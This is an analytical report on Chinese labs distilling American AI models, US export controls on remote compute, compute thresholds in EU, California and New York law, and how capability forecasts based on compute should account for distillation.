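### Do chip shortages make labs distil more?

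A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts Chinese developers who are short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes. The Straits Times, which carried the report, adds that Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for compute. This supports the idea that shortages encourage distillation, though the engineer is a single anonymous source and the cities' policies cover many techniques.

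Yusuf Mahmood argued in his testimony to the House committee on China, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), that Chinese companies turn to illicit methods because they are short of capital, talent and chips. He also thought the steady gap between Chinese and American models was a sign of copying, because independent innovation would be unlikely to keep the Chinese models a consistent few months behind. But the gap hasn't been very steady, since Epoch AI's estimates range from four to 14 months. A lab that copies published methods would also tend to stay a little behind without distilling anything. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

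Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, thinks Chinese labs distil mainly because they are short of data. American labs buy training material from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to write and check examples. Xu found no full-fledged industry like this in China. Researchers at one lab told his group that they had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. If Xu is right, Chinese labs would distil a good deal even with plenty of chips, and tighter chip controls would increase distillation less than they would if the main motive were a shortage of chips.

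The behavior of American labs partly supports him. xAI, Thinking Machines and Zyphra have all trained on other companies' outputs, though US export controls don't limit how many chips they can buy. A lab can also have both motives, because with a teacher model's answers it needs neither the experts nor the compute to produce the examples itself.

According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in September 2026. In February it had counted 3.4 million. The increase came before the latest chip limits, so it can't be a response to them, and better detection may account for part of it. The increase also weakens the earlier comparison between Moonshot and MiniMax, because Moonshot's total is now above the 13 million that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February.

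The evidence is clearer that labs change suppliers when access becomes difficult. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had started distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Constantin also reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These cases show that a lab adapts quickly, as Lucas would have expected, but they don't show that it substitutes distillation for chips.

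### Do the controls limit distillation too?

Distillation lets a Chinese lab learn from a model that someone else trained on chips the lab isn't allowed to buy, which could be seen as defeating the purpose of export controls. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls but still considers them worthwhile. It argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, as some observers believe, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits distillation as well as ordinary training.

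The Commerce Department's latest rule, which targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them, offers a way to test that argument. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

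The table shows how long some training jobs would take on 750 H100s at the speeds assumed earlier. Real runs would be slower, particularly for a model as large as K3, which needs many chips just to hold its parameters.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| SFT of a K3-sized model on 20 billion tokens, as in Olmo 3's dataset | 9,000 | 12 hours |
| RL on the scale of R1-Zero, with 5,000 tokens per attempt | 18,000 | 1 day |
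| SFT of a K3-sized model on 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate for Moonshot's and MiniMax's early campaigns | 180,000 | 10 days |
| Pretraining a K3-sized model on 32 trillion tokens | 14 million | about 2 years |

A lab under the limit could therefore train on any plausible amount of distilled text, but it couldn't pretrain a model like K3 in a useful time. Collecting the text takes hardly any of the lab's own chips, because the teacher runs on the provider's. If the earlier guesses about Claude's size and speed are right, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have occupied 400 to 900 H100s belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners. Such a campaign is a form of remote access to American compute, and this one would have used about as much as the new rule lets a Chinese company rent from one data centre without a licence.

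Anthropic's argument is right about the base model but weak about the distillation itself. It is less clear whether it applies to RL. R1-Zero's run was small, but labs now use far more RL, and a teacher's text can't replace the student's own attempts. A lab with a licence problem might also divide the RL work, because generating attempts and testing models can run in separate places, whereas pretraining needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The limit applies to one data centre or to linked ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a company may be able to rent smaller amounts of compute from several unlinked ones.

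In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects measures against distillation to have an earlier effect, on the post-training (SFT and RL) that labs do for intermediate releases. He expects limits on remote compute to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

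The effect will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips, and Z.AI has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese labs less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If he is right, a forecast based on the first year of the new limits could overstate their long-run effect.

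### What would happen if Chinese labs lost their American teachers?

A lab that could no longer use American models would instead have to train on answers from its own model or open-weight models, or on examples that people write.

A lab that used its own model instead of an American teacher would need more compute, though not an impossible amount. Suppose it wants correct solutions to a million hard problems. The teacher succeeds in one attempt out of four, and the lab's own model in one out of 50. The lab then needs about 4 million attempts from the teacher or 50 million from its own model, at 10,000 tokens each. The teacher's attempts cost $1 million. If the lab's model has 100 billion active parameters, its attempts take 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5% of R1's training compute but would occupy 750 H100s for almost six weeks. The lab loses time and needs more chips while the government is trying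 to limit them.

This method fails on problems that the lab's model never solves. People can write solutions to those, but at a much higher price. If an expert earns $100 an hour and spends two hours on each problem, 5,000 examples cost $1 million, which any large lab could afford, but a million examples cost $200 million. Experts could replace a teacher model at the start of training in a new subject, as in the first stage of SFT for R1, but a lab would struggle to replace a whole dataset this way.

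Xu expects a cut-off to be "a temporary setback for some labs". He argues that a data industry has low margins and few barriers to entry, so Chinese companies will create one if labs are willing to pay. Creating one would be far easier than building the machines that print advanced chips. He thinks independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because labs inside large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their own products. Xu noted that Anthropic hadn't accused any lab inside a large company. Its largest accusation is now against Alibaba, which suggests that these labs are also tempted to distill.

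Chinese labs may not have to wait for a domestic industry to supply their training data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China found in a joint report that American companies already help to supply the data that trains Chinese models. These suppliers include data-labelling firms, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Congress could try to close that route too, which would make a cut-off more costly.

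Xu also suggests that tolerating some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, because a student that only follows its teacher won't overtake it. But Xu accepts that resourceful students do overtake their teachers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also saw a risk in depending on distillation, and their paper on distilling o1 warned Chinese developers that relying on it too much could stifle original innovation.

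American officials expect more from a cut-off, and one considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The two House committees concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither statement includes an estimate of how far a lab would fall behind without those capabilities. Saif Khan estimates that the gap could almost double, which implies a delay of months.

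The first evidence of what partial restrictions do came in November 2026, when Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new limits on compute could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to The Business Times, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says it can match models with two to three trillion. Safeguards slowed Moonshot's work, but the company found other models to distill from. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more only if it loses all its overseas compute.

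These reports come from anonymous people, and a company can exaggerate outside obstacles to explain a late product. They still favour Xu's view about distillation. The reported delays from safeguards have been short so far, and the larger delay that Moonshot fears would come from losing chips. But the two kinds of restriction also strengthen each other, because a lab without a teacher has to produce more examples on its own chips, and a lab lacking chips has more to gain from a teacher. Blocking both could therefore set a lab back by more than the two separate effects combined. GLM-5.5 can't show how much more, because Z.AI faced both restrictions at once.

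### What governments did in 2026

In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models. The government would then consider sanctioning them under emergency economic powers or adding them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of organisations that US companies generally can't supply without a licence. The House China committee went further in its own report, saying the Commerce Department should treat model extraction as industrial espionage and the Justice Department should consider prosecutions.

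The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directs, issued its memo on Chinese distillation the same month. The Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had promised to act against foreign companies exploiting American models, as China narrowed the gap with the United States in AI.

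In July, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who made no concrete commitments. By 21 July, five days after Moonshot launched K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also threatening sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On 23 July he wrote on X that when Chinese firms' covert distillation crosses into intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". His post left open how Washington would decide when distillation had become theft.

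After the three US agencies published their advisory in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also reported that China would retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Beijing's support for distillation in manufacturing is consistent with this defence but has no bearing on whether particular firms used fake accounts.

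*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Bessent's threat had not led to any listing by mid-October. Huizenga's bill had also made little visible progress. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote compute the next day, and it took effect on 19 November. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee and co-sponsored Huizenga's bill, said the rule closed loopholes that China had been exploiting for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It loosened the controls on paper by rescinding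 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, and with it a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two governments' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace,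 fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test it.

On 20 November, the two House committees published their joint report, which calls for new penalties for illicit extraction and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. On 1 December, the Commerce Department issued guidance requiring some data centres that already provide Chinese companies with large amounts of compute to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Officials will decide case by case.

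The binding US measure limits compute, while US action against distillation has mostly been warnings, advice and proposals. If labs adapt to policy, as the Lucas critique suggests, this gives Chinese labs a stronger reason to distil without making it much harder. AI companies' own safeguards are the main obstacle to distillation, and officials don't control how strict those are. Generous licence approvals would give labs less reason to change their behaviour.

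### Whose compute counts under the law?

Governments also use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate, and distillation complicates these laws in a similar way. A developer may be able to build a capable model while staying below the threshold, especially if the law doesn't count the teacher's compute.

Suppose a lab uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute, Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and trains on 100 billion tokens from a rival's model. Generating those tokens took 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The rival used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train that model, about as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

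| Compute counted | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own training | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus writing the teacher's text | 4.02 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 5.04 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so a lab that uses its own teacher must include the compute for writing the text. The preamble doesn't specify what to do when another company's model wrote the text, but this makes no practical difference for this lab because writing it adds only 0.5% to the total. Counting the teacher's training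 as well, as the European Commission's draft guidelines proposed, would raise the model's total from 40% of the threshold to 50 times the threshold.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer that builds on someone else's open-weight model therefore has to include that model's pretraining. But SB 53 has no provision for counting the compute used to train a teacher whose answers the developer trained on. The example model comes to 4% of the threshold, even though much of its ability may come from a teacher well above the threshold.

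The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3's final training is just above the $5 million threshold. The example model would have counted as a frontier model if its training cost that much and it was smaller than its teacher, since the act defined distillation as training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. But the act's main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a lab with only this one would have been exempt from them.

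Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The model in the example can still count as a frontier model if the amended definition keeps the clause on distillation, but not if the act uses California's definition alone.

If a law counted the teacher's whole training run, even a tiny model fine-tuned on 1,000 of the teacher's answers would reach a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though nobody would think that model dangerous. New York's original approach excludes such models by setting a minimum cost for the distilled model. But both approaches require someone to know which teacher the developer used and how much compute went into it. American labs rarely publish the compute figure, and a developer that used fake accounts is unlikely to name the teacher.

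## How should a forecast based on a lab's compute allow for distillation?

A forecaster can keep the usual formula for predicting capability from compute and add a term for what a lab learns from other companies' models. That term is uncertain and shrinks as the lab catches up with those models. A forecaster who leaves it out will underestimate labs that distil and may also misjudge how much extra compute helps other labs.

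### The formula

Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute like this:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k sets how much capability rises with compute. The last term, b, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, so a better training recipe gives more capability for the same compute. The researchers estimated k separately for three generations of Meta's Llama models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168.

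On their scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, a bit more than a third of the gap between them. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but with different units. GPT-4 has about 126 points and GPT-5 has 150, so 0.39 corresponds to roughly 9 ECI points. The lowest of the three Llama slopes gives about 6 points and the highest about 11. The illustrations below use a round 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

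Ho and colleagues also found that models that rank higher on their capability scale can finish longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people. By their conversion, ten times the compute lets a model handle tasks about four times as long.

### Why the researchers left distilled models out

F covers only the compute used to train the model itself. A distilled model gets some of its capability from a teacher whose training compute isn't in F, so it scores higher than its own compute would suggest. The difference then shows up in b, as if the lab had better algorithms. To avoid this, Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled.

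The researchers doubted that they could cleanly exclude distilled models. Labs often don't disclose how they made a model, and some of the best models may be partly distilled. For example, the researchers suggested that OpenAI could have distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have also trained on synthetic data, and it is unclear how much of it should disqualify a model.

They therefore repeated the analysis in an appendix with distilled models included. This added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which has a slope of 0.15, and lowered the average slope only from 0.168 to 0.1625. Their estimate of algorithmic progress fell from about sixfold to about fivefold a year.

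So their main result doesn't depend much on which models they label as distilled. But the check is weak evidence about comparisons between labs, because they measured each slope inside one company's model family, where the models probably had similar access to teachers. If distillation raises every model in a family by the same amount, the slope stays the same. A forecaster who compares Moonshot with Anthropic can't assume that distillation raised both labs' models equally.

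### Adding a term for distillation

The compute-equivalent gain, written here as g, multiplies F:

$$C = k \ln(gF) + b = k \ln F + k \ln g + b$$

Here g covers only what a lab gains from someone else's stronger model. If a lab gains nothing this way, g = 1 and the extra term disappears. Leading labs also distil their own models, but that gain belongs in b as part of their recipe.

Suppose a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and an equally good training recipe. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold, so the table uses gains of 3 and 5. It shows how many ECI points behind the leader the lab would be, with two other compute gaps for comparison. All the numbers are illustrative.

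| Leader's compute advantage | Gap without distillation | Gap with a gain of 3 | Gap with a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 | 0 | 2.2 ahead of the leader |
| 10 times | 10 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 20 | 15.2 | 13.0 |

If a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute, distillation removes about half of the predicted gap at a gain of 3 and about 70% at a gain of 5. With a gain of 5, the lab performs as if it had half the leader's compute. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the leader could then handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the lab could, instead of the four times predicted from compute alone.

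The same gain removes a smaller share of a larger gap. Against a leader with 100 times the compute, a gain of 3 to 5 removes only a quarter to a third of the gap on a log scale. In the top row, the lab overtakes the leader by copying it, so a constant gain can't be right when the two labs are close.

### How distillation flattens the slope

The same omission distorts the slope if a forecaster estimates it by comparing labs. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the true slope is 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and scores 150. A second lab uses 10^25 FLOP and would score 140 on its own, but distillation adds 5 points, as much as about 3.2 times the compute would, so it scores 145. A line through the two labs rises by only 5 points for a tenfold increase, half the true slope.

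That forecaster would expect the leader to score 155 with 10^27 FLOP, but the true figure is 160. They would expect a newcomer with 10^25 FLOP and no teacher to score 145, but the true figure is 140. They would therefore underestimate how much compute matters for any lab that has no stronger model to distill from.

Comparing models from different years creates the opposite bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line to all of them counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.22 when they fitted one line to all the models for which they had compute estimates, compared with 0.168 within families. Distillation's effect should be easier to see among models released at about the same time. The table lists five from July and August 2025, with figures from Epoch AI.

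| Model | Company | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |

The best-fitting line through these five models rises by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with roughly 9 in the Llama families. Without Grok 4, it rises by about 6.5. Distillation would produce a flatter line, but five models is a very small sample, and Epoch AI marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

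Grok 4 and GPT-5 also show that distillation isn't the only possible reason for a model to score higher than its compute suggests. OpenAI got a higher score than xAI with about an eighth of the compute, and nobody suggests it did so by learning from Grok. Differences in efficiency between labs can therefore be as large as the gain that Epoch AI attributes to distillation.

### How the same error inflates algorithmic progress

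Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute from the total improvement and crediting algorithms with the rest. If the slope is too low, they subtract too little. They then convert the remainder into compute using the same low slope, which inflates the answer a second time:

$$\text{yearly efficiency gain} = 10^{A/S}$$

A is the number of ECI points a year that compute doesn't explain, and S is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year, as they have since September 2024. Suppose also, for illustration, that their developers use four times as much compute each year.

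| | True slope of 10 | Flattened slope of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year from compute | 6 | 3 |
| Points a year from algorithms | 8 | 11 |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed | about 6 times | about 160 times |

Halving the slope turns sixfold progress into 160-fold progress. The Llama estimates are also sensitive to the slope. Ho and colleagues get a fourfold improvement a year with Llama 2's slope of 0.20, and a twentyfold improvement with Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models, so the low slope must have another cause, and they trust the twentyfold estimate less than the others.

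Distilled models can also inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a sixth in a year, and a lab also gets a fourfold saving from a teacher it doesn't disclose, its model will seem to show 24-fold progress. Comparing single models released close together is even riskier. By Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply progress of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, a year.

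An inflated rate matters most when a forecaster applies it to a lab that can't distil. In the example, someone using the flattened slope would expect a lab with fixed compute to improve by 11 points a year through algorithms alone, when the true figure is 8.

### The ceiling set by the teacher

Distillation helps a lab in proportion to how much better its teacher is, so a forecast should let the benefit shrink as the lab catches up. One simple rule is that the lab closes a fixed share, w, of the distance between what its own compute would give it and the best teacher it could use some months earlier:

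$$C_{\text{lab}}(t) = C_{\text{own}}(t) + w\,\big[C_{\text{teacher}}(t-d) - C_{\text{own}}(t)\big]$$

C_own is the formula's prediction from the lab's own compute, and d is the delay. The second term applies only while the teacher is better. Nobody has measured w, but for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and no delay, gains of 3 to 5 correspond to a w of about 0.5 to 0.7.

If a lab would score 140 on its own, its teacher scores 150, and w is 0.6, the lab scores 146. If the leader then uses ten times as much compute and its next model scores 160, the lab will eventually reach 152 without using more compute for its own training. If the lab instead raises its own compute tenfold, it reaches 150 on its own, which matches the old teacher, so it has nothing more to gain from that teacher.

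A forecast for a distilling lab therefore needs the leader's compute as well as the lab's own. It also needs to account for the delay. At 14 points of progress a year, a three-month-old teacher is 3.5 points behind its owner's best current model, and with a w of 0.6 this lowers the student's score by about 2 points.

A student can outperform its teacher on some tasks, so the ceiling isn't absolute. But Epoch AI argues that a lab with little compute can overtake the frontier only through its own innovations, since copying methods or training on a rival's outputs mainly helps it catch up. Distillation could make overtaking easier, though, because a lab that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

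### What the measured gaps can show

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged by four months from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind wasn't clearly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model won in at least 5% of simulations of the measurement error. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

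The gap averaged 8 ECI points, with a range of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure therefore understates how far the open models lag.

SCSP gives ECI scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. That 5-point gap equals about four months of progress, so K3 was closer to the frontier than earlier open-weight models were on average.

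The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

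AISI warns against applying this result to other capabilities or assuming that open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3 to estimate the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

These figures show how far behind the followers are, but not why. With a slope of 9 or 10 points, a six- to eightfold advantage in compute would produce an 8-point gap. If the leaders had ten times the compute, the followers' other advantages would be equivalent to multiplying their compute by only about 1.3 to 1.6, compared with 6.5 to 8 if the leaders had 50 times the compute. Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

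Even if forecasters knew the leaders' compute, the leftover factor would combine distillation with better algorithms, copied ideas, rented chips that outsiders didn't count and tuning for benchmarks. These causes are hard to separate, as the dispute over K3 showed. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was about 3 points behind the American frontier in January 2025, by SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart. With a tenth of o1's compute, it should have been 9 or 10 points behind. The difference of 6 or 7 points looks like the effect of having about five times as much compute, but the public evidence that R1 copied an American reasoning model is weak.

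The trend over time is also hard to interpret. In SCSP's snapshots, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The American agencies date most of the alleged distillation campaigns to mid-2025 or later. The gap was therefore smallest before most of the campaigns began, which would be odd if distillation were the main reason it narrowed, though the campaigns' effects would take time to appear. SCSP says that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from the gains due to distillation.

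### What to track besides a lab's own compute

**Use of other labs' APIs.** The most direct sign of distillation is how much a lab spends on other companies' models, but few labs publish this. The amounts are also small next to a computing budget, so a forecaster should count tokens as well as dollars. The best public substitute is the number of exchanges that providers such as Anthropic attribute to each lab. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have drawn about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Both measures miss a lab that trains on a public dataset of Claude's answers.

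**Access to teachers.** For each model a lab releases, a forecaster can record the score of the best model the lab could have queried a few months earlier. Open-weight models should be included, since no provider can switch them off. The record should also note whether the provider hid the model's reasoning traces. A model that a company limits to its own staff or a few trusted customers shouldn't count as a teacher for anyone else.

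Two labs with equal final training runs can have very different total compute. Suppose each uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its final run, which is 12% of one lab's research compute (MiniMax's share in 2025) and 40% of the other's. Their totals are then about 3.3 × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP, a threefold difference. The total should also include rented chips and the compute a lab uses to generate its own training text.

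**New and private tests.** K3 topped Arena's public ranking of website code but solves only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The analysis had limited data, and some private tests may run open models through outside hosting companies that make them perform worse.

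Ho and colleagues found less sign of benchmark tuning. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading labs publish than on ones they don't. That equals two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. But this is an average over all models, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect in models that learned from a teacher's answers to familiar kinds of question.

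### A test: withhold the teacher

If distillation matters as much as some officials think, labs that depend on it should fall further behind when American companies withhold their strongest models, while labs that train without outside teacher models should be unaffected. The rule with a w of 0.6 gives a rough idea of what to expect.

Suppose a lab's own compute would leave it 10 points behind the leader, and distillation cuts this to 4. The leader then withholds every new model, while each lab's own compute would still improve its models by 14 points a year. After six months the gap is about 8 points. After nearly nine months it reaches 10, because the lab has caught up with the last model it could query and now depends on its own compute. The gap then stops growing, as long as the lab keeps a tenth of the leader's compute. If the gap stayed at 4 instead, either distillation was worth much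 less than the example assumes or the lab found another teacher.

The effect would be hard to see in one model. Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2.5 is 148, with a range of 145 to 155, so a change of 4 to 6 points could be measurement error. Data from several labs over about a year of releases would be more reliable. Evaluators would also need access to the withheld models. If they compare only public models, the leader's score won't change, and the dependent labs will seem to be catching up while they fall behind.

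Hacking skills already offer a partial version of this test, because Anthropic blocks many requests for help with advanced attacks. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly compared K3 with American models whose safeguards were switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results for two tests. In one, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The other uses AISI's simulated company network.

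| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the Chrome flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 was much closer to the American models on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, while the blocked hacking answers never reached its training data. That fits the prediction, but K3 may also have had little security training, or be weaker on the hardest problems in general. It also did badly on FrontierMath Tier 4, even though Claude isn't blocked from answering mathematics questions.

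Lags measured in months don't support The Decoder's reading much either. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking. It estimates that open models trail by about as much, seven months, on a test that asks models to reason about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task providers have no reason to withhold help with.

A better test would follow the same labs before and after a provider withholds a model, and compare their results on the skills the provider withheld with their results on those it left available. It would also have to account for changes in compute. The limits on Chinese companies' rented chips took effect in November 2026, so a lab that falls behind in 2027 may have lost its chips and the model it was distilling from at about the same time.

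### When own compute is enough

Epoch AI argues that compute is still the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It doesn't expect smaller labs to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute by inventing better methods, and points out that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances.

Copying those advances helps, but it takes time. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Even if a lab understood a rival's new method immediately, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that labs that copy still have to pay for research of their own.

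That leaves distillation, which cuts the compute needed several-fold. But savings multiply, so if distillation cut it by a factor of 4 and copying by a factor of 2, together they would cut it by a factor of 8, close to the tenfold gap. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that poorer labs could close that gap. It observes that the gap in capability has stayed fairly steady along with the gap in overall compute, but this is also weak support, because a lab that distils from a leader with a constant advantage would trail by a steady amount too.

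Epoch AI expects the compute gap between American and Chinese labs to grow in the near term, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. It thinks the Chinese labs are unlikely to narrow the gap in capability much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI names as Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may already be widening. Leading labs can also use more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

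A forecast from compute alone is good enough for the leading labs, which have no stronger outside model to learn from. It also works well when the difference in compute is very large. If the leader has 1,000 times the compute, a 3- to 5-fold gain from distillation closes only about a fifth of the predicted gap. Compute alone is also enough for a forecast to the nearest year or two, because distillation moves the lab in the tenfold example forward by only four to six months.

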